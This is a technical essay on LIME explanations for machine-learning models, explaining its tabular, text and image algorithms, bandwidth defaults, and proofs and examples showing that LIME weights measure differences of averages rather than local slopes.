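# Semantic drift in LIME explanations: when local feature weights stop matching what a model relies on

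## How LIME turns perturbed inputs into feature weights

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016, together with an open-source Python package that handles tables, text and images. It needs no access to the model's internals. LIME runs the model on many altered inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to them. The user sees the formula's coefficients, usually as a bar chart with one bar per feature.

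*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), a mathematical analysis of the method, includes a typical LIME chart for a random forest (an average over many decision trees) on Boston housing data. One of the bars is for LSTAT, the share of "lower status" residents in a district. LSTAT is low in this district, and its bar is positive. Most people will conclude that low LSTAT pushed the predicted price up, so the model relied on LSTAT. They may well be right, but that depends on what the length of the bar measures, which in turn depends on choices inside the algorithm that the chart doesn't show.

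The *black box*, written f, is the model being explained. LIME queries it without inspecting its internals. The *instance* is the input whose prediction the user wants explained. A *perturbed sample* is an altered copy of the instance, or a synthetic input, on which LIME queries f. The *surrogate* is the simple model that LIME fits to the outputs, and a *LIME weight* is one of its coefficients. If the black box is a classifier, f stands for the probability it gives to one class, so the LIME weights are in units of probability.

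### The algorithm for tables

A black box small enough to check by hand makes the steps easier to follow. Take two features, both spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the training data, and let

f(x₁, x₂) = s(x₁) + 0.2·x₂, where s(x₁) is 1 if x₁ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

The instance is (0.9, 0.4), so the output to explain is 1.08.

**Binning.** LIME divides each numerical feature into four *bins* at the quartiles of a training set, so that each bin holds a quarter of the rows. Any representative table can serve as this training set, even if it wasn't used to train the black box. In the example, the cuts fall at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for both features, which puts the instance in the top bin of x₁ and the second bin of x₂. The bins appear as labels on the bars of the explanation chart. In a chart for the iris flower data, for example, one bar is labeled "4.35 < petal length <= 5.10".

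To create a perturbed sample, LIME picks one of the four bins for each feature separately, with equal chance. It then draws a value inside that bin from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges, using the mean and spread of the training data in that bin. It creates 5,000 samples this way by default. This step doesn't use the instance, so a perturbed sample of tabular data is a made-up row rather than an altered copy of the instance, and may not share a single bin with it.

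**Querying and coding.** LIME runs f on every sample and keeps the output. It then replaces each sampled feature value with a code, 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the instance's own value and 0 otherwise. For x₂ in the example, 0.26 and 0.49 both become 1, while 0.51 and 0.99 both become 0.

**Weighting.** Samples that resemble the instance count for more in the fit. The *proximity weight* of a sample is

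π = exp(−D² / 2ν²),

where D is the distance between the sample and the instance, and ν, the *bandwidth* or kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. LIME measures D on the codes. The instance's own codes are all 1, so D² is just the number of features that left the instance's bin. Here are three samples from the example, with the package's default bandwidth for two features, which is about 1.06:

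| Perturbed sample | Output of f | Codes | Features outside the instance's bin | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.7) | 1.14 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.06 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| (0.6, 0.1) | 1.02 | 0, 0 | 2 | 0.41 |

**Fitting.** LIME now looks for the intercept β₀ and the LIME weights β₁, …, β_d that minimize

Σᵢ πᵢ · (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ βⱼ²,

where zᵢⱼ is the code of feature j in sample i. This is ridge regression: ordinary weighted least squares plus a penalty λ on large coefficients. The default λ is 1, which is next to nothing against a sum over 5,000 samples. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on a linear black box at each of three penalties, and saw the weights shrink only at λ = 1,000. The exception is a very small bandwidth. Nearly all the proximity weights are then close to zero, and even a small penalty starts to bite.

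LIME's chart shows the largest weights by absolute value, ten of them by default. The package selects these features by fitting the surrogate on all features, keeping those with the largest weights, and fitting again on these alone. If the user asks for six features or fewer, the package instead adds features one at a time according to how much each improves the fit.

In the example, the LIME weights are 0.67 for x₁ and −0.03 for x₂, apart from sampling noise. When x₁ is in its top bin, s is always 1. Only one of the other three bins lies above 0.5, so s averages 1/3 when x₁ is outside the top bin, and the difference is 2/3. For x₂, the average value is 0.375 inside the instance's bin and 0.542 outside it, and 0.2 times that difference is −0.03. The bandwidth does not affect these weights because f is a sum of single-feature functions, but it does affect the weights for most real black-box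 models.

Running LIME again draws new samples and gives slightly different weights. But as the number of samples grows, the weights converge to fixed values, their *large-sample limit*. Garreau and von Luxburg derived an explicit formula for this limit.

### The bandwidth, and which default is the real one

The bandwidth ν is supposed to make the explanation local. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes what goes wrong at either extreme. If ν is very large, every sample counts about equally, and the surrogate has to summarize f over its whole range. If ν is very small, only samples that stayed in all of the instance's bins count. Those samples all have the same codes, so the surrogate cannot separate the features' effects and collapses to a constant.

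Changing the bandwidth can reverse the sign of an explanation. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper simulated data in which the target follows a sine wave along one feature, trained a random forest on them and explained a single point. The surrogate in this experiment was a straight line in the feature's own value. With a bandwidth of 0.08, the line had a slope of −4.5, which matches the curve at that point. With a bandwidth of 2, the slope averaged 0.64 for the same model and point.

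So the default bandwidth matters, and the published accounts of it disagree. The LIME package's API reference gives "sqrt (number of columns) * 0.75", which matches the source code's 0.75√d, where d is the number of features. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives √(0.75d), and *Explaining the Explainer* gives 0.75d. Other tools set their own value. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the same Python package, fixes the bandwidth for tables at 25 regardless of d. This is also LIME's default for text, where distances run on a scale up to 100.

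The table shows what each version means for a black box with ten features. The last column gives the proximity weight of the most distant possible sample, which falls outside the instance's bin for all ten features. The instance itself has weight 1.

| Bandwidth | Value at d = 10 | Weight of the most distant sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75√d (the Python code) | 2.37 | 0.41 |
| √(0.75d) | 2.74 | 0.51 |
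| 0.75d | 7.5 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.99 |

The top two rows differ only modestly, and the slip does not affect the theorems in *Looking Deeper*, which hold for any positive ν. In the bottom two rows, there is almost no proximity weighting.

Even the true default is not very local. The 0.41 does not depend on the number of features, because D² and ν² both grow in proportion to d. A typical sample falls outside the instance's bin for three quarters of the features, yet it still counts about half as much as the instance. With ten features, the chance that a sample matches the instance's bin on every one is one in 4¹⁰, about one in a million, so a run of 5,000 samples will almost never include such a sample. The weights reported for the instance therefore come almost entirely from rows that differ from it in several features at once.

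According to Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty (2025), in the package manual *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, the R version of LIME uses the same four quantile bins and 5,000 samples as the Python version. But its default distance is Gower's, which divides the difference in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results over the features. The proximity weight is 1 minus this distance, computed on the sampled values rather than the codes, with no bandwidth. The R code uses the exponential formula, with a bandwidth of 0.75√d, only if the user picks another distance. (Kopper gives the R default as an exponential kernel with width √d, which does not match the current code.) Two analysts with the same model and data can therefore get different charts from Python and R, even if both use the default settings.

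### Text and images

For text, the features are the distinct words in the document. LIME creates each perturbed sample by randomly choosing how many of these words to delete and then which ones, and it removes every occurrence of each chosen word. It codes a word as 1 if it remains and 0 if it was deleted. The LIME reference for the text explainer lists 5,000 samples, a bandwidth of 25 and cosine distance. Here, the distance depends only on the share of distinct words that remain.

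For images, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighboring, similar-looking pixels. In each perturbed copy, every patch has a 50% chance of being filled with its average color (or with gray in the R version). The Python package defaults to 1,000 samples and a bandwidth of 0.25. This is equivalent to the text default of 25, because the text code multiplies its distances by 100. In both cases, a copy with half of its parts missing has a proximity weight of 0.50, and a copy with nine tenths missing has a weight of 0.02. Both defaults are considerably more local than the default for tables.

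The meaning of a 0 also depends on the kind of data. In a table, it means that the feature's value came from one of the other three bins. In text, it means that the word is absent, and in an image, that a flat patch of color covers the region. A LIME weight is always a comparison between the feature as it is and one of these alternatives.

### What "relied on" can mean

A user who concludes that a model relied on LSTAT could mean at least three different things. Each is a legitimate sense of *reliance*, meaning what the model's output depends on for the instance being explained.

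- The **local slope** is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ at the instance: how fast the output moves if someone nudges the feature a little and leaves the rest alone.
- The **replacement effect** is the output at the instance minus the average output after swapping the feature's value for others drawn from the data, again with the rest held fixed. It depends on where the replacements come from.
- **Use** is a yes-or-no matter. The black box uses a feature if there are two inputs anywhere that differ only in that feature and get different outputs.

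The small function from above is enough to pull them apart. At the instance (0.9, 0.4), with replacements drawn evenly from 0 to 1:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Local slope | 0 | 0.2 |
| Replacement effect | 0.5 | −0.02 |
| Use | yes | yes |
| LIME weight | 0.67 | −0.03 |

Someone who wants to know which small change would move this output should look at x₂, since x₁ sits on a flat stretch where small changes have no effect. But if the question is why the output is high compared with other cases, x₁ accounts for practically all of it. An auditor checking whether the model uses a forbidden attribute at all has to flag both. These are all reasonable questions, but a single bar chart cannot answer all three.

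In this example, the LIME weights are close to the replacement effects, and the weight for x₂ has the opposite sign from the slope. One toy function doesn't establish a general rule. Garreau and von Luxburg proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that for a linear black box the LIME weights are proportional to the partial derivatives, but the factor of proportionality varies with the bin the instance falls in and can be negative, as it is for x₂ here. They also showed in *Looking Deeper* that, in the large-sample limit, a feature the black box never uses gets a weight of zero. A zero weight doesn't prove that a feature is unused, though, because at certain bandwidths the weight of a feature that does matter can also cancel to zero.

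### Fidelity and semantic drift

*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the black box on a stated set of samples. The choice of samples makes a large difference. The Python package returns two figures related to fidelity. One is the surrogate's output at the instance, which the user can compare with the black box's output. The other is R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, computed over the perturbed samples and weighted by their proximity to the instance.

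For the two-feature example, the surrogate gives 1.075 at the instance, very close to the true output of 1.08. Over all the samples, however, its R² is only about 0.40, because a single code for "x₁ left its bin" cannot separate the samples that landed above 0.5 from those that landed below. Neither figure shows that the weight of x₂ and the slope of x₂ have opposite signs.

That mismatch is an instance of *semantic drift*, which here means the gap between what a user thinks a LIME weight measures about the model's reliance on a feature and what it actually measures. Linguists use the term for changes in a word's meaning over time, and it is not standard in the LIME literature. The size of the gap depends on what the user means by reliance. In the example, the gap is large if the user wants local slopes and small if the user wants replacement effects. It also depends on the bandwidth, the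 sampling method, and the bins, words or patches LIME uses, any of which can change while the label on the bar stays the same. Drift is a separate problem from noise, because a weight can be the same to three decimals in every run and still not measure what the user thinks it does.

Views on how serious the drift is in practice fall into roughly three camps. Some hold that LIME weights show what the model relies on near the instance if the surrogate fits well there. Others hold that a weight measures the difference between two averages of the model's output, and that this amounts to reliance only if that difference is what the user wanted to know. The most pessimistic view is that no local explanation, from LIME or any other method, can reveal what a complex model relies on.

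## The case for reading the weights as what the model relies on

The view that LIME weights show what a model relies on goes back to the paper that introduced the method. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that a model can be too complicated to summarize as a whole and still behave simply near any one input. They pictured a classifier with two features and a winding boundary between its classes. No straight line closely matches the whole boundary, but a line can follow it well around a single point, and the tilt of that line shows how much each feature matters there. A feature that matters a lot elsewhere may not matter at this point, and vice versa.

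They wanted more than the local slope. They noted that gradients are hard to interpret when a model is confident, because the output has flattened out and the gradient is near zero. In the two-feature example above, x₁ is on such a flat stretch. Their experiments come closer to the replacement effect, with deletion as the replacement. They looked for the parts of the input whose removal would change the answer.

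Ten years on, people still read the weights this way. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, takes a high local R² to mean that the coefficients represent the model's local behavior. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that used LIME or SHAP, a related, more popular method that also scores each feature. About 75% of the papers used the scores to infer the direction of a feature's influence, and 98% used them to infer its strength. Reading the weights properly therefore requires their sizes to be right as well as the list of features.

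### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models simple enough to inspect, because an explanation is hard to check without knowing what the model uses. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and for each set trained a logistic regression and a decision tree that used at most ten words for any one review. LIME returned ten words for each of the 400 test reviews, using 15,000 perturbed samples and settings tuned by cross-validation. On average, it recovered more than 90% of the words the model used, for both models and both sets of reviews.

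They also tried a greedy method, which deletes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction flips. It did much worse on the decision trees, because changing one feature at a time often has no effect on a tree. If either of two words is enough for a positive prediction, deleting one of them doesn't change the prediction. LIME deletes many words at once, so some of its samples lack both. This is an advantage of using samples that differ from the instance in several features.

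But recall only tests reliance in the sense of whether the model uses a word. It ignores the sign and size of the weights, and it doesn't penalize an explanation for including words the model doesn't use.

Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues did depend on the size of the weights. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and asked, for each test review, whether the prediction would change without them. They found the true answer by rerunning the black box without the marked features, and LIME's answer by removing the same features from the surrogate. LIME's answer matched the true one more often than the answers from three alternatives did, on both sets of reviews and for all four kinds of black box, including a random forest. The comparison was somewhat favorable to LIME because two of the alternatives don't produce weight sizes. For those two, the simulated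 user distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained a marked feature.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photos chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two were wrong, one for a husky in snow and the other for a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photos again with LIME's explanations.

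| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This result is decent evidence that LIME can expose a crude flaw. The researchers had planted the flaw, so they knew that snow was the right answer. But there was no comparison group, and some students might have noticed the snow by looking at the photos again. The result is also weak evidence that the sizes of the weights are accurate, since a student only had to notice that the highlighted patches were background.

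I find it more telling, as a matter of design, when people act on an explanation and the model changes.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It scored 94% on its own test set but only 57.3% on new web pages about religion, because it relied on words from message headers such as "Posting" and "Host". Crowd workers with no training in machine learning struck out words that seemed irrelevant in LIME's explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Accuracy on the new pages rose over three rounds. Deleting the listed words would have had no effect if the classifier had not been using them.

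When researchers can't read a model directly, they often remove the top-ranked features and see how the output changes. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) used this test and concluded that LIME's top three features are important to a neural network. For XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees, the predictions shifted by nearly the same amount whether the test removed 3 features or 82. That could mean that LIME's ranking is uninformative, or that the model relies only on the top three features. Removing three random features would help show which explanation is right.

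### Two results that hold for almost any model

Experiments cover only the models tested, but Garreau and von Luxburg proved two properties of LIME for tabular data that hold for any black-box model with bounded outputs, however nonlinear.

First, LIME gives unused features a weight of zero. It draws each feature independently, and the proximity weight is a product of one factor per feature. In the weighted sample, whether an unused feature stays in its bin is therefore statistically independent of the model's output, so the regression gives that feature a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a wine-quality model that did not use six of its features, and all six weights were zero apart from sampling noise.

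LIME gives an unused feature a weight near zero even if that feature is strongly correlated with a used one in the training data. If a credit model uses income and ignores postcode, an ordinary regression of its outputs on postcode, using real applicants, would find a relationship because the two are correlated. LIME's sampling removes that correlation, so income's effect isn't attributed to postcode. A weight clearly different from zero, once sampling noise is ruled out, therefore shows that the black box uses the feature. This gives an auditor looking for a forbidden attribute a strong guarantee, although a weight of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the attribute.

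The other property is additivity. If a black box is the sum of two functions, its LIME weights in the large-sample limit are the sums of their weights:

β(f + g) = β(f) + β(g).

When LIME fits its weights by least squares, the weights are a linear function of the black box's outputs. A random forest's prediction is an average over trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. If the black box is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's weight depends only on that feature's function.

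Additivity also limits how much a small change in the model can change the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg's bound implies that if the outputs of two models with ten features never differ by more than 0.01, each weight differs by at most about 0.14 at the package's default settings. This worst-case bound is loose, but it rules out very different explanations for models whose outputs are nearly identical everywhere LIME samples.

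### Linear models, and a test of the sizes

A linear model is the obvious place to check sizes, because its coefficients are there to compare with. If the black box is f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b, then by Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the default algorithm, the weight of feature j in the large-sample limit is

βⱼ = aⱼ · (mean of xⱼ in the instance's bin − average of its means in the other bins),

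where the means are those of the sampled values. Doubling aⱼ doubles the weight, but the factor in brackets differs from feature to feature.

Garreau and von Luxburg had already run into this in *Explaining the Explainer*, using a version of LIME that measures distance on the feature values themselves. They gave it ten features and the black box

f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂,

and ran it 20 times with 10,000 samples and a bandwidth of 1. The results agreed with their theory:

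| Feature | True coefficient | LIME weight | Weight ÷ coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 10 | 11.4 | 1.14 |
| x₂ | −10 | −4.1 | 0.41 |
| x₃ to x₁₀ | 0 | about 0 | – |

LIME picks out the right two features and gets both signs right. But a user who compares the bars will conclude that x₁ matters almost three times as much as x₂, even though a one-unit change in either moves the output by the same amount. The ratio changes with the bandwidth. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against taking the values of the coefficients too seriously.

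The signs are correct partly by luck. With the default algorithm and features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor in brackets is −0.5 in the lowest bin, −0.17 in the second, 0.17 in the third and 0.5 in the highest. A coefficient of 10 therefore gives a weight of 5 if the instance is in the top quarter of the feature's range and −5 if it is in the bottom quarter. The −5 is correct as a measure of the replacement effect, which is what the bar's label describes, since a low x₁ does pull the output down compared with other values. But it misleads anyone who reads a negative bar as "raising this feature lowers the output", which Wang and colleagues describe as the typical reading.

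LIME's weights are more reliable for text. In a common setup, a linear model multiplies a coefficient for each word by the word's TF-IDF value, a score that is high for words frequent in this document and rare in others. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the LIME weight is then about 1.36 times that product at the default settings. Because this factor is the same for every word, the weights are the right size relative to each other, apart from small errors that depend on document length.

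### Without bins, the weights become slopes

The uneven factors come from the bins, and users can turn binning off in the Python package. Wang and colleagues proved that, without binning, LIME recovers a linear model's coefficients exactly in the large-sample limit if it samples from a normal distribution centered on the instance. For 10x₁ − 10x₂, the weights would be 10 and −10.

The theorem holds because, without bins, the surrogate has the same form as the black box and can match every output perfectly. The proximity weights make no difference, since there are no errors to weight, and the effect of the ridge penalty shrinks as the number of samples grows. The same reasoning works for almost any way of sampling, as long as the features vary enough to separate their effects. The theorem is a reassuring check, but it doesn't cover nonlinear models.

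Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, went further. They studied a version of LIME with no bins, no penalty and no proximity weights, which draws its samples from a normal distribution with variance σ² around the instance. Closer points are more common in such a sample, so the sampling itself does the job of the proximity weights. In the large-sample limit, the weight of feature j is

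βⱼ = cov(xⱼ, f(x)) / σ²,

the covariance of the feature with the output, divided by the variance. By a result in probability called Stein's lemma, this equals the average of the partial derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ over the same cloud of points. That average is already an explanation method in its own right, SmoothGrad, which needs access to the model's gradients. LIME gets the same numbers from queries alone.

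For a smooth model, the weights are local slopes averaged over a neighborhood whose size the user sets. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two methods on small neural networks trained on simulated data, Polish company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions, and found that the explanations were nearly the same from about 100 samples. They also proved that nearby instances get similar explanations, though this guarantee weakens as σ shrinks or the model's gradients grow.

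Stein's lemma requires a function without jumps, so the link to gradients does not carry over to decision trees, random forests or XGBoost. The two-feature example above has a step at x₁ = 0.5 and is flat in x₁ everywhere else, so SmoothGrad gives x₁ a score of 0. The covariance formula gives 0.60 at the instance if σ is 0.4, because some samples land on the far side of the step, and almost exactly 0 if σ is 0.1. LIME's answer is arguably more useful here, because a gradient does not capture the step. For x₂, which enters linearly, this version of LIME gives the correct slope of 0.2, whereas the default algorithm gave −0.03.

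A similar result holds for images. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, the weight of a patch resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is another established method, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one.

### A small attention model

Modern language models are far from linear. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) provides the closest thing to a theorem about them, analyzing LIME on a text classifier with a single attention layer. Attention combines information from different words and gives each word a score for how heavily it counts. Many researchers use these scores as explanations.

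Lopardo and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the LIME weight of a word that occurs once. The weight is 1.5 times the difference between the word's contribution to the output and the contribution that a placeholder for an unknown word would make in the same position. A word's contribution is its attention score times its content as processed by the final layer. If the final layer cancels the word's content, the attention score drops out of the LIME weight, however high it was, though the raw score would still mark the word as important. LIME weights can also be negative, while attention scores can't, so only LIME can show that a word counted against the prediction.

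This supports the view that LIME weights reflect what affects the output, not just what looks active inside the model. It also shows how much the weights depend on the placeholder that replaces a removed word, since a word that contributes about as much as the placeholder gets a weight near zero, even if both contribute a lot.

### What these results assume

The zero-weight and additivity results require only that the black box has bounded outputs, that the instance lies within the range of the training data, and that there are enough samples for noise and the ridge penalty to become negligible. The results about size require much stronger assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume an exactly linear model and Agarwal and colleagues assume a smooth one, both with the bins switched off. The attention formula assumes one layer, long documents and no repeated words, although Lopardo and colleagues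 found that it still worked reasonably well on reviews with repetitions.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of their argument. If a model labels sepia-toned photos as "retro", no set of patches can explain the label, because the tone is in all of them. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbed samples and treating a poor fit as a warning sign.

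The model probably doesn't have to be exactly linear. Garreau and von Luxburg argue that it can curve slightly near the instance, if the bandwidth is not too large. When they tried a nonlinear model of Boston house prices at a bandwidth of 1, the weights roughly matched the values predicted from its partial derivatives. But this only helps if the samples that count are near the instance. At LIME's default settings for tabular data, most of them are not, so the model would have to be close to linear across most of the training data, and people rarely need LIME for a model like that.

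## The case that the weights measure a difference of averages

A LIME weight has an exact meaning even if the black box is far from linear. For tabular data with the default bins and plenty of samples, a feature's weight is the average output over the synthetic samples that share the instance's bin for that feature, minus the average output over those that don't. Samples closer to the instance count more in both averages. On this view, LIME is still working correctly when a weight disagrees with what the model does at the instance, because the weight measures a difference between two groups of samples. It matches the model's reliance on the feature at the instance only if the model behaves there as it does on average.

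### Solving the regression on paper

The central theorem of *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the exact meaning of the weights. Garreau and von Luxburg derived it by solving LIME's regression symbolically, without the ridge penalty.

Put the codes into a table Z with one row per perturbed sample. Each row starts with a 1 for the intercept, followed by the sample's d codes. Let W be the diagonal matrix of proximity weights and y the column of black-box outputs. By the textbook solution for weighted least squares, the coefficients with the smallest weighted squared error are

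β̂ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy.

Both ZᵀWZ and ZᵀWy are sums over samples. Dividing them by the number of samples gives averages, which approach their expected values as the number of samples grows, by the law of large numbers. In the averaged ZᵀWy, the intercept's entry approaches E[πf] and feature j's entry approaches E[πzⱼf], where E[·] is the expected value over LIME's random samples, π is the proximity weight, and zⱼ is the code for feature j. The black box f appears only in these entries.

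The other matrix depends only on the sampling and the bandwidth. With p bins, a sample lands in the instance's bin for a given feature with probability 1/p, and that feature then costs it no proximity weight. Otherwise the feature multiplies the sample's weight by exp(−1/2ν²). On average, each feature contributes a factor of

c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) · exp(−1/2ν²).

LIME draws the features independently, so these factors multiply:

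E[π] = cᵈ,  E[πzⱼ] = cᵈ / (pc),  E[πzⱼzₖ] = cᵈ / (pc)².

The ratio 1/(pc) is the share of the total proximity weight that belongs to samples in the instance's bin for one feature. For two features at once, the share is the product of the single shares, which means that the codes are uncorrelated in the weighted sample. This makes the matrix easy to invert. In the inverse, the row for feature j has just two nonzero entries, one for the intercept and one for feature j itself, so the codes of the other features drop out of the answer:

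βⱼ = c⁻ᵈ · ( p²c²/(pc − 1) · E[πzⱼf] − pc/(pc − 1) · E[πf] ).

That is the theorem, and it becomes much easier to read after dividing each expectation by the amount of weight behind it. Let A_in be the proximity-weighted average output over samples in the instance's bin for feature j, A_out the same average over samples outside it, and A_all the average over all samples. Then E[πf] = cᵈ · A_all and E[πzⱼf] = cᵈ · A_in / (pc), and the formula turns into

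βⱼ = pc/(pc − 1) · (A_in − A_all) = A_in − A_out.

Garreau and von Luxburg describe the weight as a difference between two weighted averages when they discuss decision trees, but the algebra is the same for any black box with bounded outputs. They also ran the real LIME package 100 times each on linear functions, small decision trees and Gaussian kernels (smooth bumps), and the results scattered around the values their theory predicted.

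### When the bandwidth is wide

If ν is large, every proximity weight is close to 1 and c is close to 1. The averages are then ordinary unweighted ones:

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) · ( E[f | feature j in the instance's bin] − E[f] ).

The first expectation is the average output over the samples that share the instance's bin for feature j. The other features in those samples take random values, regardless of their values at the instance. E[f] is the average output over all samples, so it is the same for every feature.

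The factor p/(p − 1), which is 4/3 with four bins, is needed because E[f] includes the samples in the instance's own bin, a quarter of the total. Subtracting E[f] from the average inside the bin therefore gives only three quarters of the gap between the averages inside and outside the bin. Multiplying by 4/3 restores the full gap.

This formula doesn't include the black box's output at the instance. It depends on the instance only through its bin for feature j. At narrower bandwidths, the proximity weights make the bins of the other features matter too, but the exact values still don't. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a wine-quality model by explaining one wine and then other points from the same bins. The explanations were indistinguishable apart from sampling noise, although the model's output generally varies within such a region.

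The wide-bandwidth form approximates LIME's behavior at the default settings reasonably well. With six features, the default bandwidth is about 1.84, and samples in the instance's bin for a given feature hold 28% of the total proximity weight, compared with 25% without proximity weighting.

LIME's weights for images and text have similar formulas. *What does LIME really see in images?* shows that, at a wide bandwidth, a patch's weight is twice the difference between the average output with the patch visible and the average output over all the altered copies. Since each patch is visible half the time, this equals the average output with the patch minus the average without it.

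According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, a word's weight is roughly proportional to the difference between the model's average output when that word is present and the typical average when some other word is present. LIME first sets the number of words to delete, so a sample that still contains a given word tends to contain more of the document's other words too. Comparing words with each other cancels out this effect.

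### A model that switches between two features

A difference of averages can be a long way from what the model does at the instance. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, use a family of models that makes this easy to see. One feature acts as a switch, and its sign decides which of two linear formulas the model applies. A simple member of the family is

f(x) = 2x₂ if x₆ < 0, and 5x₄ otherwise.

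The six features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The model never uses x₁, x₃ or x₅. The instance has x₂ = 0.8, x₄ = 0.9 and x₆ = −0.4, so the switch selects the first formula and the output is 1.6. The model returns 1.6 here whatever the value of x₄.

LIME cuts the features at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so x₂ and x₄ fall in their top bins, where values average 0.75. A few lines of arithmetic give the weights at a wide bandwidth.

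Over all samples, 2x₂ and 5x₄ both average zero, so E[f] = 0.

Among samples with x₂ in its top bin, half have a negative x₆ and output 2x₂, which averages 1.5. The other half output 5x₄, which averages 0. The average across both halves is 0.75, and multiplying it by 4/3 gives a weight of 1.0.

Among samples with x₄ in its top bin, the model's output averages 0 for the half with a negative x₆. For the other half, the output is 5x₄, which averages 3.75. The average across both halves is 1.875, and the weight is 2.5.

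Among samples that share the instance's bin for x₆, the output is always 2x₂, which averages 0. The weight of x₆ is therefore 0.

| | x₂ | x₄ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local slope | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement effect | 1.6 | 0 | −1.45 |
| Use | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME weight | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The longest bar on the chart belongs to a feature with no effect on this output. The chart shows no bar for x₆, the feature that turned that one off. If x₆ took other values from its range, the output would average 3.05 instead of 1.6, so its replacement effect is large. It gets no bar because it only chooses between two formulas that have the same average.

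In the two-feature example at the start, the LIME weights were close to the replacement effects. That black box was a sum of single-feature functions, so holding the other features fixed or varying them made no difference. Here the effect of x₄ depends on x₆. The replacement effect holds x₆ at −0.4, while LIME averages over values of x₆ on both sides of the switch.

If x₆ changes from −0.4 to 0.4 and the other features stay the same, the output jumps to 4.5, all of it from x₄, and x₂ no longer matters. The wide-bandwidth weights are still 1.0, 2.5 and 0. With the default bandwidth, the weight of x₂ goes from 1.04 to 0.96 and that of x₄ from 2.40 to 2.60, so a user would see nearly the same chart for two cases that the model handles by different rules.

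The same thing happens in models with no switch. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on a function of two features that is flat except for one bump. They explained the tree's predictions at points far from the bump, where its output is also flat. If a point lined up with the bump along the first feature, that feature still got a large positive weight. They consider this undesirable and suggest using a distance that doesn't depend only on the codes.

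They also expect the problem to fade when there are many features, because a point is less likely to line up with a bump. This is true of a bump that occupies a single bin on every feature. With ten features and four bins per feature, a bump of height 1 can't produce a weight above 1/4⁹, or about four millionths, at a wide bandwidth. But the switching model depends on only three features, however many the table contains. Adding a hundred unused columns would leave the wide-bandwidth weight of x₄ at 2.5 and bring the default weight closer to 2.5, because the default bandwidth grows with the number of features. Shallow decision trees are more like the switching model than the bump, because each branch tests only a few features.

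### Should an inactive feature get any credit?

Amoukou and Brunel think a local explanation must give no importance to a feature that neither influences the model's output nor depends statistically on a feature that does. They argue that LIME breaks this rule even with independent features and unlimited samples.

Whether they are right depends on what "influences" means. LIME satisfies the rule if it means influence anywhere, because features that the model never uses get a weight of zero. But if it means influence at the instance, the weight on x₄ clearly violates the rule. Amoukou and Brunel mainly mean influence at the instance, since they object that features from the switching model's inactive formula get credit. SHAP has the same fault. It adds a case's feature values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes in the expected output. In half of the orders, x₄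 is added before x₆, while either formula could still apply, so x₄ gets a SHAP score of about 1.1 at this instance.

Amoukou and Brunel's LIME experiment is weaker than their argument. They ran LIME on the switching model with coefficients of 0 for x₁, 2 for x₂, 0 for x₃ and 5 for x₄, and plotted the weights of x₁ and x₃ for cases where the switch is negative. Both weights were nonzero, which they took as evidence that LIME gives weight to locally irrelevant features. But with those coefficients the model doesn't use x₁ or x₃ on either side of the switch, so in theory both weights should be zero.

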